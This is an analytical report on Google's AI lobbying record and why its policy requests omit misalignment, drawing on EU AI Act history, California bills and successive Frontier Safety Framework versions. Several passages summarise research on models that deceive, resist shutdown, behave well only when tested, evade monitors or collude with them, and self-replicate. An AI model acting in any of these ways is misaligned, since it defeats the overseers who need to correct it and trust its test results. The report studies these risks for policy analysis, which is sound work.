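Google reacted quickly to ChatGPT, declaring a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its core search business, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, recounts in *Byte by byte* (2023) that Google then hastily released its own chatbot, Bard.

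When Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that a single team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and that its research would help power the company's next products (Pichai and Hassabis, in *Google DeepMind*). Hassabis (2023) wrote in his own note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, that the new unit had to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. Both men also promised safe and responsible development. Their notes show that the merger was partly meant to increase speed, but not whether Google became less cautious as a result. Since the merger, the researchers who warn about misalignment have worked in the same unit that has to deliver Gemini.

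In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge after a backlash over a defense contract called Project Maven. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, Nolan reports. Google dropped the pledge more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and the decision fits an interest in defense contracts better than a fear of losing search users to a chatbot. It also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, which matters because Google's lobbyists mostly offer voluntary measures in place of binding rules.

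The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. This would matter if the new rules had kept warnings about AI from the public, because published research might then understate the gap. But Shah and colleagues published their long paper on severe harm that same month. Holding back research that competitors could use is commercial behavior, which is different from hiding the dangers.

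The pressure on Google has gone up and down since 2022. In late 2025 its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. By the following summer Google was behind again. In May 2026 it presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it the next month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan counted three missed deadlines by August, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding.

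These events show that Google was under pressure and reorganized itself to move faster, but none of them was a lobbying decision. The claim that the race explains the gap also requires evidence that Google changed what it asked of lawmakers.

### What Google asked for before ChatGPT

Google had a detailed position on AI law well before the race that followed ChatGPT. Google's *Policy perspectives* lists eleven official submissions between November 2019 and January 2022 to authorities in the United States, the European Union and India. A Google white paper on AI governance proposed only limited legislation but asked governments to help in five areas, including safety and liability, according to Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*.

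Pichai's January 2020 article in the Financial Times, *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* (Pichai, 2020), seems to be the statement that best fits the race claim. He argued that companies can't build a new technology and leave its use to market forces. He had no doubt that AI needed regulation, and he named deepfakes and abuses of facial recognition as his concerns. A reader who compares the article with Google's 2025 submission to the White House might conclude that Google had changed its position by then.

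But Pichai had also asked for a proportionate approach that weighed potential harms against social opportunities (Global Government Forum, *Google CEO calls for AI regulation*, 2020). Google explained what it meant by this on 28 May 2020, in a 45-page response to the European Commission's white paper on AI, which had proposed rules for high-risk uses in sectors such as healthcare and transport. According to *Google Urges EU to Use Current Laws, Not New Ones* (Foo, 2020), Google wanted the Commission to rely on existing laws and fill any gaps with principles that built on them. It opposed wider liability for AI and mandatory requirements on training data.

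The Commission had suggested assessing high-risk applications before release. In *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, a blog post about the same submission, Google said it preferred to extend each sector's existing reviews, which it thought would avoid duplication and probably speed things up. Where no existing rule covered an application, Google proposed that companies assess themselves against official guidance, possibly with more scrutiny after launch. It also said it already had internal review processes.

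A year later, Google commented on EU plans to change liability law. Its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules* (July 2021) called the existing framework fit for purpose and said the company had yet to see real-world evidence of problems. Google used a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, if Politico's paraphrase about "known" risks is accurate.

### The fight over general-purpose AI

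The most useful comparison concerns general-purpose AI, models that people can adapt to many tasks. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 left these models out. It regulated high-risk uses, such as decisions about hiring or credit, and put the main duties on whoever supplied a system for such a use. In November 2021 the Council, where the EU's national governments negotiate, added the models to its own draft. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, then proposed duties for their makers.

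Months before ChatGPT came out, Google opposed applying the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose models. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a Corporate Europe Observatory report based largely on documents the group obtained under freedom of information laws, describes how Marian Croak, the Google vice president responsible for its work on responsible AI, argued against this at a Politico conference in April 2022. She also argued that the law should distinguish better between the responsibilities of users, deployers and providers. In practice, a company that adapted a Google model for hiring, rather than Google itself, would have had to ensure compliance.

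Google made the same argument in private. It told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI. In a paper dated 11 July 2022, Google wrote that general-purpose systems are not themselves high-risk and that some of the Act's requirements, including those on data governance and transparency, "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

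The software trade group BSA opposed a later version that September, complaining that the Czech government, which had taken over as chair of the Council, wanted general-purpose AI to meet most of the Act's requirements before reaching the market, regardless of risk. In December 2022 the Council adopted a text that left the Commission to decide the question later. ChatGPT had been released only days earlier, long after Google did the lobbying that Schyns describes.

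Corporate Europe Observatory wants stricter rules and chose its quotations accordingly, but the dates and quoted words come from Google's own documents and a public event. They show that Google was resisting duties on the makers of general models at least seven months before the race began.

In these early disputes, critics of general-purpose models worried mostly about bias, invented facts and offensive output, and misalignment was not at issue. Google defended a broader principle, that legal duties should apply to using a model, not to developing it. NetChoice later used much the same principle against SB 1047.

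### What Google asked for afterwards

Google's position a year after ChatGPT was similar. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google wrote to EU governments in September 2023 that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models), and only when they are deployed for high-risk uses. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (Google, 2023) gave more detail in October. Google wanted to limit rules for general-purpose AI to high-risk applications and exempt low-risk ones, including the developer's own products. It objected to making outside testing mandatory before and after release regardless of the identified risk. It proposed that developers of the most advanced models follow a code of practice that the Commission would draw up with industry and outside experts.

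The code was a small concession. In the 2022 documents that Schyns quotes, Google resisted duties on model makers and offered no model-level alternative. By October 2023 it accepted that very capable models might bring new risks, and that the Act could name addressing them as an objective if voluntary codes supplied the details. The Parliament had by then voted for duties on foundation models, so Google may have been offering the least it thought legislators would accept. Either way, the change was the opposite of what the race claim predicts.

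| Issue | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers of general models | 2022: none under the high-risk rules; companies that adapt a model should comply | 2023: only in high-risk applications, plus a code of practice for the most advanced models | Slightly softer |
| Checks before release | 2020: existing sector reviews, otherwise self-assessment | 2023: no universal outside testing; 2025: voluntary federal evaluations | Little |
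| Training data | 2020: no mandatory requirements | 2023: no duty to disclose copyrighted material | Little, though the proposed duties differed |
| Liability | 2020 and 2021: keep the current framework | 2025: developers not responsible for customers' misuse | Little |
| Regulation in general | 2020: necessary, if proportionate | 2025: policymakers pay too much attention to risks | Harsher tone |

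The clearest change in Google's lobbying after ChatGPT was in its tone, and it came late. In October 2023, Google still called safety an important goal of the AI Act. Its harshest language came in its March 2025 submission to the White House, and the change of audience explains that language at least as well as the release of ChatGPT does.

Google's later gains and losses in the AI race don't support the claim that competition explains the gap either. If competitive pressure hardened Google's lobbying, the lobbying should have softened when Gemini 3 took the lead in late 2025. It didn't visibly do so, although Google said so little about New York's RAISE Act that winter that a change could have gone unnoticed. Hassabis called for a US testing body in July 2026, when Google had fallen behind again and had just missed its June deadline.

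These comparisons are still consistent with a weaker version of the race claim, that the race may explain why the gap persisted or grew, though not how it began. Google's position stayed about the same while AI models became much more capable and DeepMind's warnings became more detailed. Without a race, the company might have moved toward its researchers' views. Google's own history isn't enough to test this, because it includes no case in which Google developed the same technology without competitors.

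### Spending and meetings

A rise in lobbying after ChatGPT would give the race claim some support even if Google's requests stayed the same. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the technology sector's declared lobbying budgets in Brussels grew 16 percent, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Most of the growth came from the largest companies. But these figures cover the whole sector and every subject it lobbied on, so they don't show how much more Google spent or whether AI was the reason. Inflation in Europe was also high in those two years, so the real increase was smaller.

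By mid-January 2023, less than seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI. Schyns found that Google had attended 28 of them, more than any other organization, followed by the European consumer organization BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Most members could choose whether to report their meetings, so the real numbers were probably higher.

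Google remained one of the most active lobbyists in the Parliament in 2023. It had ten meetings on AI with European commissioners or their staff that year, again more than anyone else and two fewer than all civil society organizations combined. Meetings in the Parliament peaked in March 2023, when members proposed obligations for general-purpose AI, and meetings with the Commission peaked after the Parliament settled its position in June.

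This timing suggests that Google was responding to legislation. ChatGPT made European politicians more eager to regulate general-purpose models, and companies lobby harder when a bill threatens their business. Google would have had this reason to lobby even if OpenAI had not been a commercial rival. An increase in lobbying after November 2022 could therefore be a response to legislators, to rivals or to both, and the number of meetings isn't enough to tell which.

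### How self-interest can lead a company to support rules

The profit claim is consistent with the evidence from the years before ChatGPT, but its weakness is that critics often treat both Google's opposition to one rule and its support for another as proof of self-interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) responded to Pichai's article calling for regulation by remarking that technology executives were embracing regulation as long as the rules were written on their terms. The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) described the same article as a preemptive strike.

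Economists have good reasons to expect both the risk research and the lobbying. Compliance takes staff and time, a failed test can delay a product, and liability exposes a company to claims of unknown size. Because of these costs, a profit-seeking company opposes rules unless it gets something in return.

One possible benefit is damage to competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from a measure that raises costs for its whole industry, including itself. The measure has to raise the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. The company doesn't need to drive competitors out of business or accept early losses, as it would in a price war.

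Suppose an AI testing rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A small developer that earns $30 million a year can't afford it and closes. If its former customers bring Google $70 million in additional profit, the rule leaves Google $20 million better off. If they bring in only $40 million, Google loses $10 million and should oppose the rule.

SB 1047 and SB 53 left less room for this strategy because their thresholds largely exempted small developers. Google could not use such a law to burden a start-up, so to pursue the strategy it would have to expect the law to hurt other large developers more than itself.

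A law that slows down new models, for example by requiring a pause for testing, could hurt Google less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on model quality is close to existential for those two rivals. Google also has cloud services, its own chips and products with billions of users, so he thought it could do very well without the best model. A pause would hurt Google least when it had no leading model to delay. On this reasoning, Google should be more willing to support testing rules when it is behind, as it was in the summer of 2026, although people commonly assume that a company under pressure will always fight regulation harder.

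Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described another way to gain from rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public argument. Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporter.

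In AI policy, safety researchers would be the Baptists, and a large developer that expects to gain from strict rules would be the bootlegger. Google employs people who could fill both roles. If its lobbyists had wanted strict rules for commercial reasons, they could have cited DeepMind's papers to Congress as evidence that Google's own scientists consider misalignment a source of severe harm, and argued that every developer should therefore have to pass tests that Google could easily afford. Instead, they left misalignment out of their main submission to the White House. Up to mid-2026, Google's behavior looks much more like an attempt to avoid costs than to impose them on rivals.

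### Regulatory capture

A company can also influence the people who write and enforce the rules. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when an authority comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture is only one possible outcome of lobbying, so evidence of heavy lobbying is not by itself evidence of capture.

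Companies had better access than others to the officials who worked on the AI Act. In the part of 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory examined, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI. Industry and trade associations took part in 84, civil society in 12 and academics in one. Kroet (2025) reports the Observatory's later claim that large technology companies also pressed the Commission to weaken the AI code of practice. In an analysis summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl traced proposals in the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package that loosens several digital laws, to the companies' lobbying messages.

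Lobbying is only one possible reason why a law might match a company's earlier request. European governments had their own reasons to regulate general-purpose AI lightly. France proposed duties on model makers in 2022 but called similar obligations too stringent in 2023, and it hoped that the new French company Mistral AI would become a European competitor to OpenAI. A French official who agreed with Google in autumn 2023 may have been thinking only of Mistral.

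Google also lost on important points. It had asked the EU to confine its rules to high-risk applications, but the final Act also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In October 2023 Google rejected computing power as a measure of a model's risk, but the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Google did get the code of practice it had suggested, but as a way to meet legal duties rather than a substitute for them. The company had unusual access in Brussels and won delays and some changes of form, but this falls well short of capture as Stigler described it.

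### A version that could fail

A version of the profit claim that counts only gains expected within a few years can be tested. Under this version, Google resists any duty on model makers that would add to its costs, and supports a rule only when it can expect such a gain. The gain could come from burdening rivals more heavily or from replacing a stricter law.

The best test of this version is whether Google resists duties whose only drawback is expense or legal exposure, because the research explanation would not account for that resistance. Corporate Europe Observatory found that during the negotiations over the AI Act, Google asked governments to remove a requirement that developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Google called the requirement "unnecessary and difficult to implement". It also objected to reporting the environmental impact of its models.

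Neither the copyright duty nor the energy duty depends on solving misalignment. A list of copyrighted works might be laborious to compile, and it would help authors who wanted to sue. The objections to these two duties therefore favor the commercial explanation over the research explanation. They are less informative about safety tests, to which the same company could have a real technical objection.

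Google's arguments in its October 2023 paper also seem to follow its interests. To oppose rules on models themselves, the company argued that safety depends on how a model is used in a specific application. A few pages later, it opposed a threshold based on the number of users by arguing that risk comes from harmful capabilities a model already has, however few people use it. The second argument is a good reason to test a model before anyone uses it, which the first was meant to avoid. Hurried drafting by a committee could also explain this inconsistency, but both arguments reduce Google's obligations.

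The limited version can also explain why the lobbyists mention misuse but not misalignment. Google can share responsibility for misuse with customers and governments, but under its own principle of liability, the developer would be responsible for misalignment. A company that wanted to limit its legal duties would therefore have little reason to mention misalignment. The research explanation is instead that lobbyists leave it out because there is nothing useful yet for a law to require.

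The limited version would fail if Google campaigned for a burdensome duty that fell on it at least as heavily as on its rivals and didn't replace a stricter law. Signing the EU code doesn't meet this standard, since the Act bound Google anyway. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* offers a more interesting candidate. It suggests that federal policymakers consider an industry-funded regulatory organization for frontier AI under federal oversight, and cites as one model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. A company that cared only about profit could willingly fund such a body if its rules displaced stricter state laws. It would have much less reason to support a body that could block a release and that left those state laws in force.

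## Does Google see misalignment as a problem for research and not yet for law?

Under the research explanation, Google's policy staff leave misalignment out of their requests to lawmakers because they think nobody yet knows how to write a useful law about it. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Misalignment is an unsolved technical problem.
2. No test can yet show reliably that a model is aligned.
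3. A law on misalignment would have to name a test that models must pass.
4. A law written now would therefore make the wrong test compulsory.

If a law named a bad test of alignment, developers would put their effort into passing it, and legislators might take years to replace it. A sincere company could well believe this, and the claims about the science are largely correct. But a law on misalignment doesn't have to name a test of alignment, and the argument for waiting to legislate assumes that it does.

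### What the tests can show

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), many techniques reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, but existing methods can't prove that a system is safe.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had explained some of the reasons a year earlier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Both lead authors worked at Google DeepMind, and their co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper separated tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. It called the second kind alignment evaluations and expected them to be the hardest to build. A model may state that it doesn't object to being shut down and still resist when it has a real opportunity. If it can recognize a test, it may behave well only during the test.

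Developers can also train a model on the test itself, in which case a good score no longer indicates low risk. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. This problem is probably the best scientific reason to keep a specific alignment test out of a statute, since every developer would have an incentive to train on it.

The April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues gives a more detailed picture of what researchers could and couldn't measure. It describes four kinds of safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause severe harm:

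- Inability: the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers support this with tests of its capabilities.
- Control: the developer would notice harmful outputs and stop them in time. To check this, a team deliberately prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm and records how far it gets. The argument has to hold even if the AI systems that monitor the model collude with it.
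- Incentives: the training process gave the system the intended goals. Nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations the system will meet in use.
- Understanding: researchers know the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. Shah and colleagues considered the field far from this.

Only the arguments from incentives and understanding would show that a model is aligned, and researchers can't yet make either convincingly. The arguments from inability and control work even if the model is misaligned. A legislature could therefore require a developer to make an inability or control argument before release, without waiting for researchers to solve alignment.

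### Rules that need no alignment test

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. For example, a regulator could bar the general release of any model that can copy itself onto rented servers and pay for them, until the developer demonstrates adequate controls. The regulator would need to test for that ability but wouldn't have to determine whether the model is misaligned.

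Other rules depend even less on the state of the science. If a model evades control, a duty to report incidents requires the company to disclose it, whatever the cause. Requiring companies to admit outside researchers may even improve the tests. Uncertainty about whether a model is aligned can be a reason to limit its release as well as a reason to delay legislation.

A law can leave the choice of test to the developer. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The company can revise its tests as the science improves, so the law doesn't make a bad test permanent. But a company can also protect itself from fines by promising very little, and Stelling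 and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Someone who favors waiting could still object to all of these rules. A limit on release needs a threshold, and tests can miss undiscovered abilities. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it much more capable. Outside evaluators were scarce in 2023. Reports of test results might alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush their own, and officials might trust a good result too much.

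Shevlane and colleagues raised all these objections in their paper, but they didn't conclude that legislation should wait. They suggested that evaluators keep some tests secret. Under one policy they sketched, developers would promptly tell each other about important alignment problems, but would report dangerous abilities only when a model passed a high threshold. They also wrote that governments could set up formal reporting of test results, require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models, and write tests for extreme risks into the rules on releasing AI. Regulation could set a minimum testing period before release, and under a mature regime a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator for a risky training run.

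### What DeepMind's researchers have written about law

No text by Google or DeepMind discussed here explains why governments should also delay rules that don't require an alignment test. Shah and colleagues came closest when they warned that premature regulation can backfire, but they exempted severe harm from the strategy of waiting to observe problems before acting. Their point that early safeguards are more likely to be counterproductive is a reason to choose rules carefully. It applies less to reporting requirements, which a government can change or abolish without anyone having to redesign a model.

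Another passage in the paper does put research before law. Shah and colleagues write that techniques for aligning a model with any chosen target would let governments regulate models "to fuzzy specifications". A law could then require a model to be fair or honest, for instance, and developers would know how to comply. This reasonably explains why a law can't yet prescribe a model's goals, but it doesn't apply to audits or incident reports.

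The researchers also gave a reason for governance while the research is still under way. They warned that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may accomplish little. If misalignment is unsolved, a careful developer needs time to work on it, and a competitor that doesn't wait can take that time away.

Shevlane and colleagues' paper, published by researchers at Google DeepMind, conflicts more directly with Google's lobbying. They observed that many governance initiatives, including the draft EU AI Act, concentrated on high-risk applications. They objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose risks even in seemingly low-risk areas. Four to five months later, Google's main request to European governments was to confine the rules for general-purpose AI to high-risk applications. Google did accept a code of practice for the most advanced models,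 so it hadn't ignored the objection completely.

Shane Legg spoke more plainly about regulation in April 2025, when the paper he wrote with Shah and colleagues came out. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, he said that regulation has to be part of society's response to AGI. He said AGI would be "a very powerful technology" and that "it can and should be regulated". He also said that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere", though not among researchers.

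If Legg meant that governments could already regulate such systems usefully, he contradicted the research explanation. But he was speaking of a future technology, and in the published remarks he endorsed no bill and gave no date. Google gave up nothing when he made the remark, so it is weak evidence of what the company would support. It does show that one of DeepMind's founders saw no conflict between calling the problem unsolved and calling for regulation. He made the remark three weeks after Google had complained to the White House that policymakers paid too much attention to risks.

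### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's rules for its models are better evidence of what it believes than an interview, because following them may require sacrifices. The rules are in the Frontier Safety Framework, a public document that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model develops them. Google DeepMind lists four versions, published within 23 months.

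| Version | Where misalignment appears | What Google does about a model that could undermine human control | Passage on other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Only under future work | Nothing specific to misalignment | None |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | An exploratory section on deceptive alignment | Monitors its written reasoning automatically in high-stakes uses | Some safeguards help society only if all relevant developers adopt them; Google's own adoption may depend on theirs |
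| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | An exploratory section, "illustrative only" | May monitor it in high-stakes internal uses; no criteria for acceptable risk | The same, without the condition on Google's own adoption |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | A joint section with AI research abilities | Assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it is unacceptable | The same as in 3.0 |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It set "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk unless the developer took precautions. A model reached the threshold for autonomy if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself. Google DeepMind treated this as a misuse risk, in which a person would direct the model to act. The framework mentioned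 misaligned AI only as a possible later addition that might require new tests and controls.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the autonomy category and added a section on deceptive alignment with two levels. At the lower level, a model understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind believed an automated monitor reading the model's written reasoning would be an effective safeguard at this level. At the higher level, monitoring no longer works, and the company offered only research. It didn't say how likely it thought deceptive alignment was.

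In the acknowledgments of version 2.0, Google DeepMind credited Kent Walker and Alice Friend, the policy officials who had represented Google in Brussels and Sacramento, with substantial contributions. Google's submission to the White House five weeks later didn't mention misalignment. Lack of awareness therefore can't explain why the policy staff left it out. They may have thought the science was too immature, but the company had just published a threshold and a safeguard that it considered effective.

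Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was harder to interpret. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced it as the company's most comprehensive approach yet, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that it accounted for models that might try to stop humans from shutting them down or modifying them. But Google DeepMind labeled the section on misalignment illustrative and set no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. It also left misalignment off its list of identified risk domains.

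Part of the concern had moved to the section on AI research, where Google DeepMind now warned that models able to speed up AI development might also be better at undermining human control. It required a safety case covering both misuse and misalignment before it would release such models or deploy them widely inside the company. The company was therefore willing to make misalignment part of a formal decision, but only for models with this ability.

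The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) put both subjects in one section and dropped the word "exploratory". Its threshold for stealth and situational awareness is worded almost the same as the lower level of February 2025. Version 3.0 had made that level only illustrative, but it now has consequences again. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and will add safeguards if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

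Other changes went the opposite way. The new stealth threshold is a "tracked" level, meant for significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments only when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim covered the deceptive alignment thresholds in version 2.0, which were critical levels. As written, it no longer covers a model that reaches only the stealth threshold. Google DeepMind also removed the separate level for models that defeat monitoring.

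The company's language about stopping work has also weakened. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold or add protocols. In February 2025 it wrote only that its response might involve a hold. Since version 3.0, the passage on response plans hasn't mentioned a hold, although Google still requires an internal review before it releases a model that has reached a threshold.

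This history supports part of the research explanation. A law that copied version 1.0 would have included an autonomy category that Google DeepMind dropped less than nine months later, and it would have had no threshold for misalignment. Researchers were changing their minds quickly, so legislators had good reason not to write any particular threshold into law.

The latest version also weakens the explanation. Google now decides whether to release some models partly by judging whether they have dangerous tendencies, though it concedes that the science is still developing and that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. If imperfect tests are good enough for that decision, a government could at least require the company to run them and report the results. Google might reply that it can correct its own rules within months, but a law can allow for that by leaving the choice of test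 open, as SB 53 does.

None of this is strong evidence yet that Google sincerely worries about misalignment. Alignment research also has commercial value, because a model that misbehaves, for example by breaking into a ticket office, is a worse product. It would be stronger evidence if Google delayed a profitable model for a long time because the model showed signs of deception. The missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro don't count, since DeepMind engineers blamed them on the neglect of coding.

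### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Since February 2025, each version of the framework has included a warning that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. When Google adopts them, they effectively protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

Security is the clearest case. Suppose Google and a competitor each have a model that can automate AI research, and Google spends heavily to protect its model from theft. If the competitor's security is poor, thieves can steal the competitor's model instead, so Google's spending protects its own property but makes the public hardly any safer. The competitor can reason the same way, so each company has a reason to wait for the other.

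A binding rule solves this problem by applying to both companies. Google wouldn't have to trust its competitor's promises, and neither company would put itself at a disadvantage by complying. The passage is therefore an argument for common rules, although Google DeepMind doesn't draw that conclusion. In version 2.0, the company described the safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. It later dropped this condition, but the incentive behind it hasn't changed.

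The same argument applies to misalignment. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that effective mitigation of deceptive alignment "requires the application of safeguards to all AI systems reaching critical capabilities". A system that escapes from a careless company can harm anyone, including a careful company's customers.

Competitors can also lower Google's own standards. When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may take into account that another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. This makes sense for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could gradually weaken everyone's standards.

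*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) analyzes a related problem, the failure to prepare for accidents that prevention doesn't stop. Society as a whole benefits from preparation, but the companies that slow down or pay for spare capacity bear the costs, so companies do too little and hope that others will do more. Mengesha expects companies to resist real constraints unless they see the rules as fair, technically justified and consistent across competitors.

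Common rules can be voluntary. Mengesha thinks transparency might greatly improve coordination without legal commitments. In the post announcing version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that collaboration would produce common standards, and added that choosing the right thresholds and safeguards would require input from society, including governments. A voluntary standard may be enough while every important developer cooperates, but it can't bind a company that refuses to join, and the framework's warning is about that case.

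### Independent assessments

Outside reviewers have examined how much the framework commits Google to do. Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that covered risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each company on each criterion and gave quotations and reasons for each score.

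Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, so Google's framework scored somewhere in between. The median was 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described open research questions instead of actual safeguards.

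The method has limits. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good. Scoring also involves judgment. Nuclear power has had decades to develop its practices, so a low score by its standards doesn't prove negligence. The assessment predates version 3.1, in which Google set out its process in more detail.

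The scores for the four groups of criteria are more useful here than the totals, because immature science would explain low scores on risk analysis better than low scores on governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions. The companies' best practices combined scored only 39 percent on risk analysis, which suggests that the whole field finds it difficult. On governance they scored 75 percent, yet the median company scored 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing. Immature science can't easily explain, for example, a company's failure to name the person who may block a release.

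These figures cover the industry, but the latest version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework has the same weakness. In version 2.0, the company named three internal councils that might approve its response when a model neared a threshold. The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph that names none. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI criticizes the paragraph for not explaining who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

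That review gives no score but is favorable overall. Its author calls the update a meaningful improvement, welcomes the earlier thresholds and stronger security, and approves of Google's decision, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, not to write a separate document for legal compliance. But the author finds the stealth threshold notably vague, with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google also says little about when outside experts will take part or what information they will get. Better science would help make the threshold less vague, but the arrangements for outside experts depend mostly on Google's willingness to make them.

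### Did Google's requests change as the tests improved?

A company that opposes rules because the tests are poor should become more willing to accept rules as the tests improve. In May 2024 Google DeepMind had no threshold for misalignment. By February 2025 it had one, and a way to check whether monitoring would catch a model trying to cause harm. By April 2026 it had committed to regular assessments. Reliable tests of alignment still didn't exist, but Google considered the available methods useful enough to inform its own decisions.

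Google's statements to lawmakers changed much less. It asked the White House only for voluntary evaluations and took no public position on the 2025 California and New York laws. The only rules based on assessments of misalignment that its policy staff accepted were those in the European code of practice, and the AI Act would have bound Google even if it had not signed the code. In its update on responsible AI, Google (2026) described its approach to risk and governance as "research-driven" and presented the Frontier Safety Framework as one of its own policies.

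By June 2026, the company had added misalignment assessments to its internal rules but hadn't publicly asked an American legislature to require them. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed that tests could become mandatory once they had been shown to work.

The research explanation passes this test only narrowly. Google can fairly say that the methods of 2026 were still too subjective to decide whether a product may be sold. But it could also have told lawmakers what those methods lacked. Shah and colleagues had explained which safety arguments worked and which didn't, and a policy team concerned mainly with measurement could have summarized this in a page, but the White House submission included nothing like it.

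Google could have made a smaller request that didn't depend on scientific progress. In the same submission, it offered to cooperate with the US government on tests of abilities relevant to national security. Officials who already had access to a model for those tests could also have checked whether it resisted being shut down, and they would have learned something even from an inconclusive result. Doubts about the reliability of alignment tests are a good reason not to ban a model for failing one, but they don't explain why Google left such checks out of its offer.

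## Is Google leaving binding rules to international bodies?

One explanation for why Google kept misalignment out of its requests to American lawmakers is that it considers national legislatures the wrong place to deal with it. Hassabis has called for international oversight since at least 2023, but Google's policy staff have mostly asked instead that companies face the same requirements wherever they do business.

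### What Google's people asked for

The most detailed proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), outlined four bodies that could help govern advanced AI across borders. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others at OpenAI and several universities.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
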